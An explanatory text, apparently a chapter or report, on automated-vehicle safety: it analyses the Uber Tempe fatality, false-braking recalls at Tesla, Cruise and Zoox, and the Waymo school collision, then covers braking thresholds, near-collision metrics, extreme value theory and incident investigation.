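On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and step in if necessary. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her.

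| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
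| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, early enough for the software to respond. But whenever the software's classification of her changed, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

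The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her when that second began. After that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 63 km/h.

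The one-second delay was only part of the problem. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the car about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h with the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, or to about 38 km/h with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. But when the woman entered the next lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking at about 3 m/s².

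The missing manoeuvre exposed weaknesses in Uber's development measures, its architecture and its usage assumptions.

The weakness in development was a gap in the specification. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for such encounters. The company therefore knew about the hazard but had not turned this knowledge into a suitable requirement for the software.

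The design had no working backup, because Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and no rule set which commands the brakes should follow if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

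Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 70 km/h, while the system's stated limit for responding to pedestrians was 69 km/h. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The factory system would therefore probably have helped.

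The usage assumption was that the operator would be watching. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. The software allowed one second for a takeover, which is much less than that and less than drivers take on average, even after a takeover request.

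Uber had evidence before the crash that some operators were not watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine. It found them on video from in-car cameras, but supervisors rarely checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem. In autumn 2017, Uber also reduced the crew from two people to one, which left nobody else in the car to notice if the operator was distracted.

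The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators contributed to the crash, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. The company's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management. This helps to explain why the weaknesses coincided. Different teams could each have had a sensible reason to suppress braking, switch off the Volvo system or remove the second operator, but someone needed to notice that these decisions all relied on the same distracted operator.

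The NTSB also listed the woman's decision to cross there as a contributing factor and found that drugs had possibly impaired her judgement. But the car had enough time to stop gently, so she was not the only cause of the emergency.

### Braking for nothing

Unnecessary hard braking is most dangerous for the people behind. They can often anticipate a stop by watching the traffic ahead, but when a car brakes for no visible reason, its brake lights are their first warning.

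Tesla's recall report of October 2021 describes false braking that began with a software update, which Tesla released on 23 October to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" software. The update introduced a communication error between two computer chips, which could occur when the car woke from standby with one chip asleep. The neural networks that processed video then ran irregularly and could calculate negative speeds for other vehicles. These errors could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking.

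Customers began to complain the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the affected cars, Tesla switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. Its engineers reproduced the error that evening, and on Monday the company began sending out a correction. It recalled 11,704 cars and knew of no crashes or injuries.

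The cause was a fault in the communication between the chips, which falls under ISO 26262, although to the driver it would have looked as if the AI had failed to understand the scene. More training images would not have fixed it. Since Tesla could reproduce the error within a day, a test that woke the car from standby in traffic would probably have found it before release.

Tesla's quick response also left some owners driving without automatic emergency braking for about a day. During that time, the company had traded the risk of false braking for the risk that a car would not brake automatically for a real hazard. This was reasonable because the braking fault was known and the exposure was short.

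Cruise's hard braking was more difficult to interpret. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three reports of rear-end collisions. Its closing document, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), counts 7,632 hard-braking events. These were selected using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate, so the total includes both necessary and mistaken braking. NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and resulted in injury.

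Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes of unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision because that person was so near, or the car could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. When the hazard comes from behind, braking makes a collision more likely, so even a correct prediction of one does not justify an emergency response designed for obstacles ahead.

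Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It presented data showing that unexpected braking was very rare in its cars, and much rarer than among human drivers. It filed the recall in August 2024 at NHTSA's request, after software updates had reduced the problem. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to overall risk, but a low rate does not show that any particular stop was justified. The ten crashes came from a fleet of about 1,200 cars, and a much larger fleet with the same weakness would have more crashes.

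In a recall filing, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox described two similar crashes that happened within four days in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as a Zoox test car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) adds that this excessive braking could occur when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed to the other side of its lane. The car's software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

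The Las Vegas car overreacted to a real cyclist, while the San Francisco car wrongly predicted what a motorcyclist would do. An engineer who recorded both as "rear-ended after hard braking" would miss this difference.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, and that three caused injuries. One of the four was not reportable under the Standing General Order. Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect because the situations were rare and the severity was low, but it introduced temporary restrictions the day after each of the April crashes, updated its software in July and November 2024, and filed a recall in March 2025. It told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred since April 2024. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a large fleet, because Zoox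 had only 258 vehicles and the triggering condition is rare.

### Setting the threshold

An emergency braking system has to act before a collision is certain, so engineers set a threshold for how likely a collision must appear to trigger braking. Lowering the threshold makes a given system brake for more real hazards, but also makes it brake unnecessarily more often.

Suppose a fleet encounters 100,000 doubtful situations, ten of which would end in a collision if the car did not brake.

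| Result | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards that cause braking | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless situations that cause braking | 100 | 10 |
| Share of braking that was necessary | 8% | 41% |

The high threshold misses two more real hazards than the low threshold. Someone who reviews only the recorded braking will still prefer it, because fewer than one in ten stops at the low threshold were necessary. Real hazards are so rare among doubtful situations that even a good system may brake unnecessarily more often than it brakes for a real hazard.

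The choice depends on how much harm false braking does. Cruise's 7,632 hard-braking events included ten crashes, or about one in 760. At that rate, the 90 additional false stops in the example would cause about 0.12 crashes, while the low threshold would prevent two collisions, making it much safer. Cruise's figure is only a rough guide because it includes necessary stops and comes from city driving. A false stop on a fast motorway could be far more dangerous. If about one false stop in 45 caused a crash, the two thresholds would result in the same number of crashes, and the engineers would still have to compare the injuries.

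Waiting for more evidence has a similar effect to raising the threshold. Uber's one-second suppression gave the software time to discard false alarms, but a car at 13.4 m/s covers 13.4 metres in that second. The delay is most harmful when detection is already late. In the earlier example, if the software confirms the pedestrian at 40 metres, the delay raises the necessary braking from 2.7 to about 4.5 m/s². If it confirms her at 20 metres, the car reaches her before it starts to brake.

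Uber gradually removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false hard braking. However, it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h. It had improved its object tracking too, which could have reduced false alarms by itself. The result does not show what would have happened at the old speed, but it illustrates that better perception can reduce both kinds of error. A car can also begin to brake gently while the software is still checking, which gives it more time and surprises the driver behind less than hard braking would.

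Companies receive much more feedback about false braking than about missed hazards. Tesla's customers complained within a day, whereas a car that would fail to brake for some pedestrians may drive for years before it encounters one of them. Engineers who respond mainly to complaints will therefore tend to raise the threshold for braking. Ford deliberately made a similar choice when it designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed.

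Zoox has had both problems. Less than a month after its recall for unnecessary braking, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. According to Zoox's recall report on that crash, at speeds above 64 km/h its cars could place too much confidence in their predictions of another vehicle's movements and then be unable to avoid a collision. The two recalls concern different situations, so they do not establish that reducing false braking caused the crash, but they show why a company should test for missed hazards whenever it makes its cars less likely to brake.

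### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries and walked to the pavement. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before it hit her.

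Waymo argued that its system had reduced the harm, citing a model in which a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 23 km/h, compared with 10 km/h for the car. If both brake at 8 m/s², the modelled driver must start braking about a quarter of a second later than the car. That is a plausible advantage for a computer, and it matters because an impact at 10 km/h has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 23 km/h.

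Waymo has made such comparisons before. The Robot Report described an earlier model of an attentive driver, called NIEON, which Waymo tested on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. NIEON prevented 62% of the crashes and Waymo's system prevented 75%. An always attentive driver is a stricter standard than an average one, since real drivers look away. But besides paying attention, a careful driver also slows down before anything has happened.

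Critics can therefore object that the human in Waymo's comparison approaches at the same speed as the car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car used "appropriate caution" in these circumstances, including whether it kept to speed limits.

A slightly lower approach speed would have made a large difference. The same braking over a fixed distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. On Waymo's rounded figures, a car that approached at 25 km/h and reacted and braked identically would have stopped just short of the child. The modelled human driver, who responds more slowly, could also have stopped from about 20 km/h, with a reaction time of between half a second and a second and braking of 8 m/s².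 Both calculations assume that the child appeared at the same distance from the car. Waymo's comparison can therefore be correct and still leave out a driver who would have avoided the collision by approaching more slowly.

The objection seems strong for this street at this time of day. A school's location is fixed and its drop-off times are predictable, so slowing down there would delay passengers very little. The objection seems much weaker as a general rule for city driving. In Waymo's defence, 27 km/h is already slow for a city street, and a car cannot crawl past every stopped vehicle in case someone runs out.

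In March, Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings on the child's movements. Video showed five vehicles queueing at a junction. The child got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road between it and the vehicle in front. Children may be about to get out of cars queueing outside a school at drop-off time, so a planner could respond to the queue before any child is visible. If the investigators decide that the Waymo car should have slowed down for the queue, the weakness was in planning, and faster pedestrian detection would not have fixed it.

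NHTSA is also looking at what the car did after the impact. According to Land Line, the car stopped almost immediately. A remote employee called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. In 2023, Cruise's car started to pull over before its remote staff could intervene.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB was still investigating in March, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion about the cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into the safety of Waymo cars around school buses.

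A school surveillance camera recorded the collision. If the school kept footage from other mornings, the investigators could test the objection about speed by measuring how fast human drivers pass the queue. The car was less careful than most drivers if they pass at 15 km/h and more careful if they pass at 30 km/h, although NHTSA could still decide that a driverless taxi should slow down more than human drivers do.

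## Near-collisions and what they predict

A near-collision is an encounter in which road users avoid contact by only a small margin of time, distance or braking capacity. Engineers study near-collisions because crashes are rare, and people would get hurt while they waited for enough crashes to analyse. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers put cameras and sensors in 100 cars and recorded a year of everyday driving. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) had only 69 crashes to analyse but about 760 "near-crashes", or 11 for every crash. They used the term for events in which somebody had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits.

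Changes are easier to detect when the counts are larger. Suppose that after a software update, crashes fall from four a month to two, and near-collisions fall from 60 to 30. The fall in crashes could easily be chance, but the fall in near-collisions almost certainly is not. However, the fall in near-collisions is evidence of a lower crash risk only if near-collisions predict crashes.

### Measuring how close it was

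Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. When one vehicle is behind another,

TTC = d / Δv

where *d* is the gap and *Δv* the closing speed. Required deceleration follows from the braking formula in section 5. If the vehicle in front keeps its speed and the one behind brakes at once, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2d)

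Post-encroachment time (PET) is for paths that cross. If one road user leaves the shared patch of road at time *t₁* and the other reaches it at *t₂*, then

PET = t₂ − t₁

A car 15 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds. The required deceleration is about 3.3 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. A reaction time of half a second raises the required deceleration to 5 m/s², and a full second raises it to 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

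The same TTC can describe very different encounters:

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.7 m/s² |
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 45 m | 30 m/s | 1.5 s | 10 m/s² |

A car with the values in the top row is rolling up to the end of a queue, while a car with the values in the bottom row will probably crash unless it can steer away. A company that counts every encounter with a TTC below two seconds would record each as one near-collision.

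TTC also fails to detect tailgating. Two cars travelling five metres apart at 30 m/s have a closing speed of zero, so their TTC is infinite. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear driver brakes equally hard one second later, the cars collide a third of a second after that.

Required deceleration accounts for speed better, but it does not include road grip. A common correction is to divide it by the maximum deceleration the car can achieve, which gives the brake threat number. In the 15-metre example, this is about 0.4 on a dry road that allows 8 m/s² and about 1.7 on ice that allows 2 m/s². If the number is above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. The crash potential index, which *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) describes, estimates the probability that the required braking exceeds the available braking.

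*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that time-based measures also have difficulty with angled approaches and sideways movements. If a car clears a junction 0.3 seconds before a cyclist gets there, projecting their speeds predicts no collision and so gives no TTC, although the PET of 0.3 seconds shows how close they came. PET can also miss a near-collision. If the cyclist brakes hard, stops just short of the car and sets off again five seconds later, the PET is more than five seconds and the encounter looks harmless. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) explains that PET is measured afterwards, directly from the recorded movements, while TTC is a prediction made during the encounter.

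None of the three measures would register the undetected cyclist in section 2 or people who are hidden. A child behind a parked van has no TTC until she steps out, and if she stays there, a car that passes too fast produces no near-collision. The measures also don't show how much harm a collision would have done, since a TTC of 1.5 seconds is the same for a pedestrian as for a lorry. Human reviewers can judge severity, but *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* points out that a near-crash leaves no impact, injury or damage to measure, and that people's perceptions of the same event vary greatly.

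Small tracking errors can also affect whether an event is counted. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, cautions that such measures are only as reliable as the recorded trajectories. If the gap in the example is uncertain by 1 metre and the closing speed by 1 m/s, the TTC could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.8 seconds, so a company with a threshold of 1.5 seconds might or might not count the event.

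### The accident pyramid

The belief that harmless events predict harmful ones is much older than automated driving. In 1931 the American safety engineer H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, numbers that safety trainers still draw as a pyramid. According to *The Heterogeneity Principle*, Heinrich held that serious accidents, minor ones and even harmless errors had the same or very similar causes, and this view became the basis for studying crashes through hard braking and swerves.

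The pyramid combines two claims, that near-collisions and serious crashes share their causes and that the ratio between them is stable. If both were true, a manufacturer could cut serious crashes by 30% by preventing any 30% of near-collisions.

Guo and colleagues tested versions of both claims and found some support. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency, so five more were associated with nearly three times the frequency. The researchers found no contributing factor in crashes that was absent from near-crashes. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes did not differ significantly by sex, age, lighting or weather.

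The ratio differed with traffic density, road alignment and road surface. Other factors made no significant difference, but they may still affect the ratio, because 69 crashes are enough to detect only large differences.

Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of estimating how dangerous a factor such as drowsiness is. Estimates from crashes and near-crashes together were always lower than estimates from crashes alone, but more precise. A plausible reason is that drowsiness can both get a driver into a dangerous situation and stop the driver from escaping it, and near-crashes reflect mainly the first effect. Guo and colleagues suggest treating the combined estimate as a lower bound, which seems sensible for finding risk factors but is not enough to predict the number of crashes.

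The most important difference Guo and colleagues found between crashes and near-crashes was whether the driver reacted. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver took evasive action in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires an evasive manoeuvre by somebody. They argue that the difference does not undermine the use of near-crashes, because a driver's reaction is not itself a risk factor. That argument is reasonable in a study of what makes human driving dangerous, but much less so in a study of an automated car, where the main question is often whether the software will react.

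In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) checked the same 100-car data with more advanced statistics and found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which the car struck a vehicle ahead. They concluded that these crashes in the study had little relevance for improving traffic safety. One reason may be that the 100-car study counted any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash, whatever the speed. This includes a bump in a car park, which may be a worse guide to fatal crashes than a near-collision on a motorway.

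The harshest critic is Ronald Knipling, a researcher on lorry safety. He argues in *Naturalistic Driving Events* (Knipling, 2015) that crashes differ so much that findings about one category do not carry over to another, and that the mixed "safety-critical events" in these datasets are not like crashes. He concludes that these events are unsuitable for most research into the causes of crashes. His main target was research on lorry drivers' working hours. For example, a driver who falls asleep drifts off the road without braking, so a collection of hard-braking events would contain few signs of fatigue. In an opinion piece, *HOS Rulemaking Based on Bad Research Method*, Knipling adds that industrial safety specialists have themselves rejected Heinrich's theory.

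A numerical example illustrates his point about mixtures. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near-collisions a year. Of these, 950 happen in slow queues, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a serious injury if repeated. The other 50 happen at fast junctions, where the chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of serious injuries is about 0.6 a year, and the junctions account for 0.5 of it. If an update removes 80% of the near-collisions in queues, total near-collisions fall by 76%, but the expected number of serious injuries falls by only 13%.

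This is an argument against mixing, and it does not rule out using near-collisions that resemble the crash in question. One response is to sort near-collisions by severity. In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), researchers for the US National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence hand-rated 2,000 near-crashes from a later naturalistic study, SHRP 2, and compared them with crashes and normal driving. They concluded that near-crashes can inform safety models for events of moderate and high severity. They also recommended research to make near-crashes more valid surrogates for extreme crashes, which are the ones a manufacturer most needs to predict.

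Another response is to stop assuming a constant ratio. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* uses an event's circumstances to estimate the chance that it becomes a crash. Its predictions roughly matched the observed crashes, but the test was weak because it included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

### Extrapolating from close calls to contact

Counting the events beyond a threshold finds near-collisions but does not give the probability of a crash, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that tries to fill this gap. Engineers also use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For near-collisions it works as follows:

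1. Choose a measure with a value that means contact. TTC is suitable because it is zero at contact. Analysts usually reverse its sign, as in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), so that higher values are more dangerous.
2. Select the extremes. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes two methods. "Block maxima" takes the most dangerous value in each block of time, and "peaks over threshold" takes every value beyond a set limit.
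3. Fit a curve to these extremes. For peaks over threshold, the standard curve is the generalised Pareto distribution.
4. Extend the curve to the point of contact, and multiply the probability there by the number of encounters beyond the threshold.

The generalised Pareto distribution gives the probability that an encounter already beyond the threshold goes further beyond it by more than *y*:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

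The scale *σ* describes how spread out the extremes are, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly the curve falls toward zero. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 kilometres and has 200 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. Contact is therefore 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold. If the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds, the predicted crash rate depends on the shape like this:

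| Shape ξ | Chance that one of these encounters reaches contact | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 524 million km |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 904,000 km |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 | 135,000 km |

With 200 encounters, the 95% margin of error for the shape is about ±0.14, so if the estimate were zero, every row would fall within the margin. At the lower end of that margin, the formula gives a crash probability of zero. The method gives a crash rate from 200 harmless encounters, but the uncertainty spans a factor of several thousand. More data would narrow that range, as would a lower threshold for what counts as extreme, but lowering the threshold makes the fit depend more on ordinary driving.

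The method needs no crash records and far less driving than waiting for crashes would. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews work by Åsljung and colleagues, who applied the method to everyday driving and got collision probabilities consistent with traffic statistics. They also found that the result depends heavily on the measure chosen. The review describes the approach as very promising but identifies one significant threat to its validity, which is that the theory's mathematical conditions may not hold in a given case.

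One important condition for predicting crashes from the curve is that a crash must be a more extreme version of the encounters used to fit it. If crashes arise in some other way, the curve may fit every near-collision perfectly and still give the wrong crash rate.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to automated and assisted driving. Anis and colleagues used recordings that Waymo's automated cars made in 2019 on six main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They divided the data into 20-second blocks and calculated a two-dimensional TTC, which projects each vehicle's steering and acceleration as well as its speed. Including the vehicles' movements and letting the model vary between sites improved a standard score of fit by 6 to 11%. However, the study had no crashes to check its predictions against. It estimates the risk in the traffic that the sensors observed, which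 is not the same as the crash rate of Waymo's cars.

In *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, Morando (2025) used block maxima of the brake threat number to compare car-following on a test track with and without ACC, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. A rear-end crash in normal following was extremely unlikely with ACC, but more likely than with human drivers. Morando attributes this to the human drivers being more cautious on the track than people may be in real traffic. The dataset was small, and a different group of drivers could have reversed the result.

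In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) used field data from Volvo cars. They also used the brake threat number, chose the threshold by balancing several criteria, and calculated the mean time between failures with a confidence interval. The interval is more useful than a single estimate because a manufacturer can plan for its worse end. But it covers only the uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the system will one day crash in a way that none of its near-collisions resembled.

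### Why an AI system may break the pattern

A ratio from human drivers can be wrong for an automated car in either direction.

It can predict too many crashes because a computer reacts quickly. In the encounter at 15 metres, an automated car that starts braking after a quarter of a second must decelerate at 4 m/s², while a human driver who takes a full second must decelerate at 10 m/s². The TTC is 1.5 seconds for both, but the automated car has a comfortable margin and the human will probably crash. An automated car could therefore have many such encounters without much danger.

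Near-collisions can also predict too few crashes. A driver who glances at a phone usually looks up in time, sometimes looks up late and has to brake hard, and very occasionally does not look up at all, so the hard braking gives warning of crashes. By contrast, a detector that has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry may miss it for the whole approach, every time. If the fleet meets such a lorry once in 10 million kilometres, its records will contain no hard braking for overturned lorries before the first crash.

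The 100-car study found 11 near-collisions for every crash. At that ratio, an automated fleet with 110 near-collisions would have ten crashes. An engineer cannot tell from the 110 near-collisions whether the real number is one, because the cars brake so promptly, or well above ten, because there are objects they never detect.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* (Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz, 2026) gives some reason to worry about unusual situations. In crash reports companies sent to NHTSA, atypical crashes more often involved pedestrians or cyclists, strange behaviour by the other party, irregularities in the road, or a driving system that had disengaged. Near-collisions in ordinary traffic are unlikely to include many such situations.

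Even a ratio measured on the automated fleet itself may not stay valid, because an update can change every car overnight, much faster than a population of human drivers changes. The 2025 review of safety validation warns that small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly, so that experience with an earlier version no longer applies.

A better estimate treats crashes after a late reaction separately from crashes with no reaction. Extreme value theory can estimate the first kind from near-collisions. Estimating the second kind requires a count of missed road users, which offline re-perception can provide. If it found 300 missed pedestrians in a million kilometres, and one in 500 missed pedestrians was in the car's path, there would be 0.6 crashes with no reaction per million kilometres. If the near-collisions indicated another 0.1 from late reactions, an estimate based on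 them alone would leave out six-sevenths of the risk.

All this weakens the case for using near-collisions to forecast crash rates, but it matters much less when they are used as warnings, because a late detection is a weakness worth fixing whatever the ratio of near-collisions to crashes.

### When somebody else started it

Companies often quickly dismiss near-collisions that another road user caused. For each event, Guo and colleagues separately recorded what the driver was doing just beforehand, what triggered it, and what evasive action followed. An explanation such as "the other driver cut in" covers only the trigger.

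Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway. In the next lane, a car at 20 m/s has been catching up with a slow lorry for five seconds, and it pulls out 15 metres ahead of the automated car. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so this is the same encounter as before, with a TTC of 1.5 seconds. The other driver was plainly at fault, but many people would have expected the lane change and eased off. If the automated car had slowed gently to 25 m/s, the same 15-metre gap would have given a TTC of three seconds and a required deceleration of 0.8 m/s², and nobody would have recorded a near-collision.

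A fast reaction can hide this weakness, but next time the gap may be eight metres, with a lorry close behind. At the same closing speed, the vehicle would then have to brake at more than 6 m/s² even if it reacted instantly.

One event of this kind is poor evidence. As with the school queue in Santa Monica, engineers can learn more by comparing the car with human drivers on the same stretch of road. They should compare how hard each had to brake after a vehicle cut in, rather than how often vehicles cut in. Other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves a generous gap, so a count of cut-ins would penalise the more careful driver.

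## Tracing an incident to its causes

Engineers investigate a near-collision much as they would a crash, starting with what the vehicle did and working back to why. They must also decide how far back to go, which *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes as balancing the available resources against the information required. The harm the event could have caused is a better guide to this decision than the harm it did cause.

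A thorough investigation has six steps:

1. Preserve the data and the exact software that was running.
2. Reconstruct the scene.
3. Replay the recording through the same software to reproduce the error.
4. Find the first wrong output that made a difference.
5. Change one factor at a time in simulation to test which ones mattered.
6. Ask why development and release did not catch the weakness.

### From the recording to the first wrong output

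Engineers need to preserve the evidence quickly because the vehicle may overwrite its memory the next time somebody drives it, and an overnight update can replace the software. They need to archive the actual weights, map and settings, because version numbers alone are not enough to rerun the software. They should also keep the training data, the test results and the record of the decision to release, so they can later determine whether anyone could have found the weakness earlier.

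Engineers reconstruct the scene by working out where everyone was at each moment. They combine the vehicle's data with other evidence, such as street camera footage and marks on the road, and have to align the clocks of the different recordings. At 15 m/s, a clock error of 0.2 seconds misplaces the car by 3 metres.

The replay should run on the same kind of computer as the car's, under the same load. In their simulations, Fu and colleagues noticed that an overloaded graphics processor could drop a video frame, which made the software miss objects. A replay in a data centre with computing power to spare would not reproduce such a miss. If the replay detects a cyclist whom the car missed, engineers should check timing and computing load before they attribute the miss to the model.

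Once engineers can reproduce the error, they compare each component's input with its output to separate perception errors from errors in prediction or planning. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that automates the causal analysis of accident recordings.

The earliest wrong output in the log is not always the cause of a collision, since detectors often make small errors. Engineers can test an error by replacing it with the correct value and rerunning the components that follow. If the car now brakes in time, the error contributed to the collision, but if the car still crashes, something else was also wrong.

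### Where replay misleads

In a replay, the other road users repeat their recorded behaviour even if the car behaves differently. Suppose a car on a motorway kept its speed beside a slip road, and a merging driver braked to fall in behind it. Engineers replay the scene with new software that slows the car down to let her in. The recorded driver still brakes, so both cars slow down side by side and the replay shows a conflict, although on the road she would probably have gone ahead.

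Replay can also make software look safer than it is. If the new software swerves into the next lane, a recorded car there may happen to leave enough room, whereas a real driver might be startled and swerve too.

The recorded sensor data also stop matching the car's position once it moves differently than it did in the recording. A car that brakes 2 m/s² harder is 1 metre behind its recorded position after one second and 9 metres behind after three, so the recorded images show the road from the wrong place. Replay is therefore good for finding out how the software interpreted the original scene, but poor for finding out what would have happened several seconds after a different decision.

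This requires a simulator that generates new sensor data and moves the other road users in response to the car. The simulated road users follow models of human behaviour, which are themselves assumptions, so engineers should try a range of them. The result depends little on how other people drive if the original software collides in 95 of 100 variations and the corrected software in three, but it depends on this a great deal if the figures are 60 and 40.

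A detector may respond differently to artificial images than to real ones, so engineers should check that the simulator reproduces the original failure before changing anything. If the detector missed a real cyclist but recognises the simulated one, no experiment in that simulator can explain the miss.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose a car failed to detect a cyclist in a dark coat against a low sun. Engineers simulate the scene with a higher sun, then with the low sun and a bright coat. If the car detects her both times, the failure depended on both conditions, and neither was the sole cause. The Cruise robotaxi's pull-over in 2023 similarly seems to have depended on both a misjudged impact and a mislabelled map.

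Changing one factor at a time fails when two errors are each enough to cause the collision. Suppose the detector missed a cyclist, and the prediction software would have wrongly expected her to stop even if she had been detected. If an engineer corrects either error alone in a simulation, the other still makes the car hit her, so the engineer might conclude that neither error mattered. The engineer can see that both mattered only by running a simulation that corrects them together.

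Engineers therefore have to test combinations of factors, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. Changing two factors at a time requires only 45 simulations, but it would miss the causes of a collision if there were three and each was sufficient on its own.

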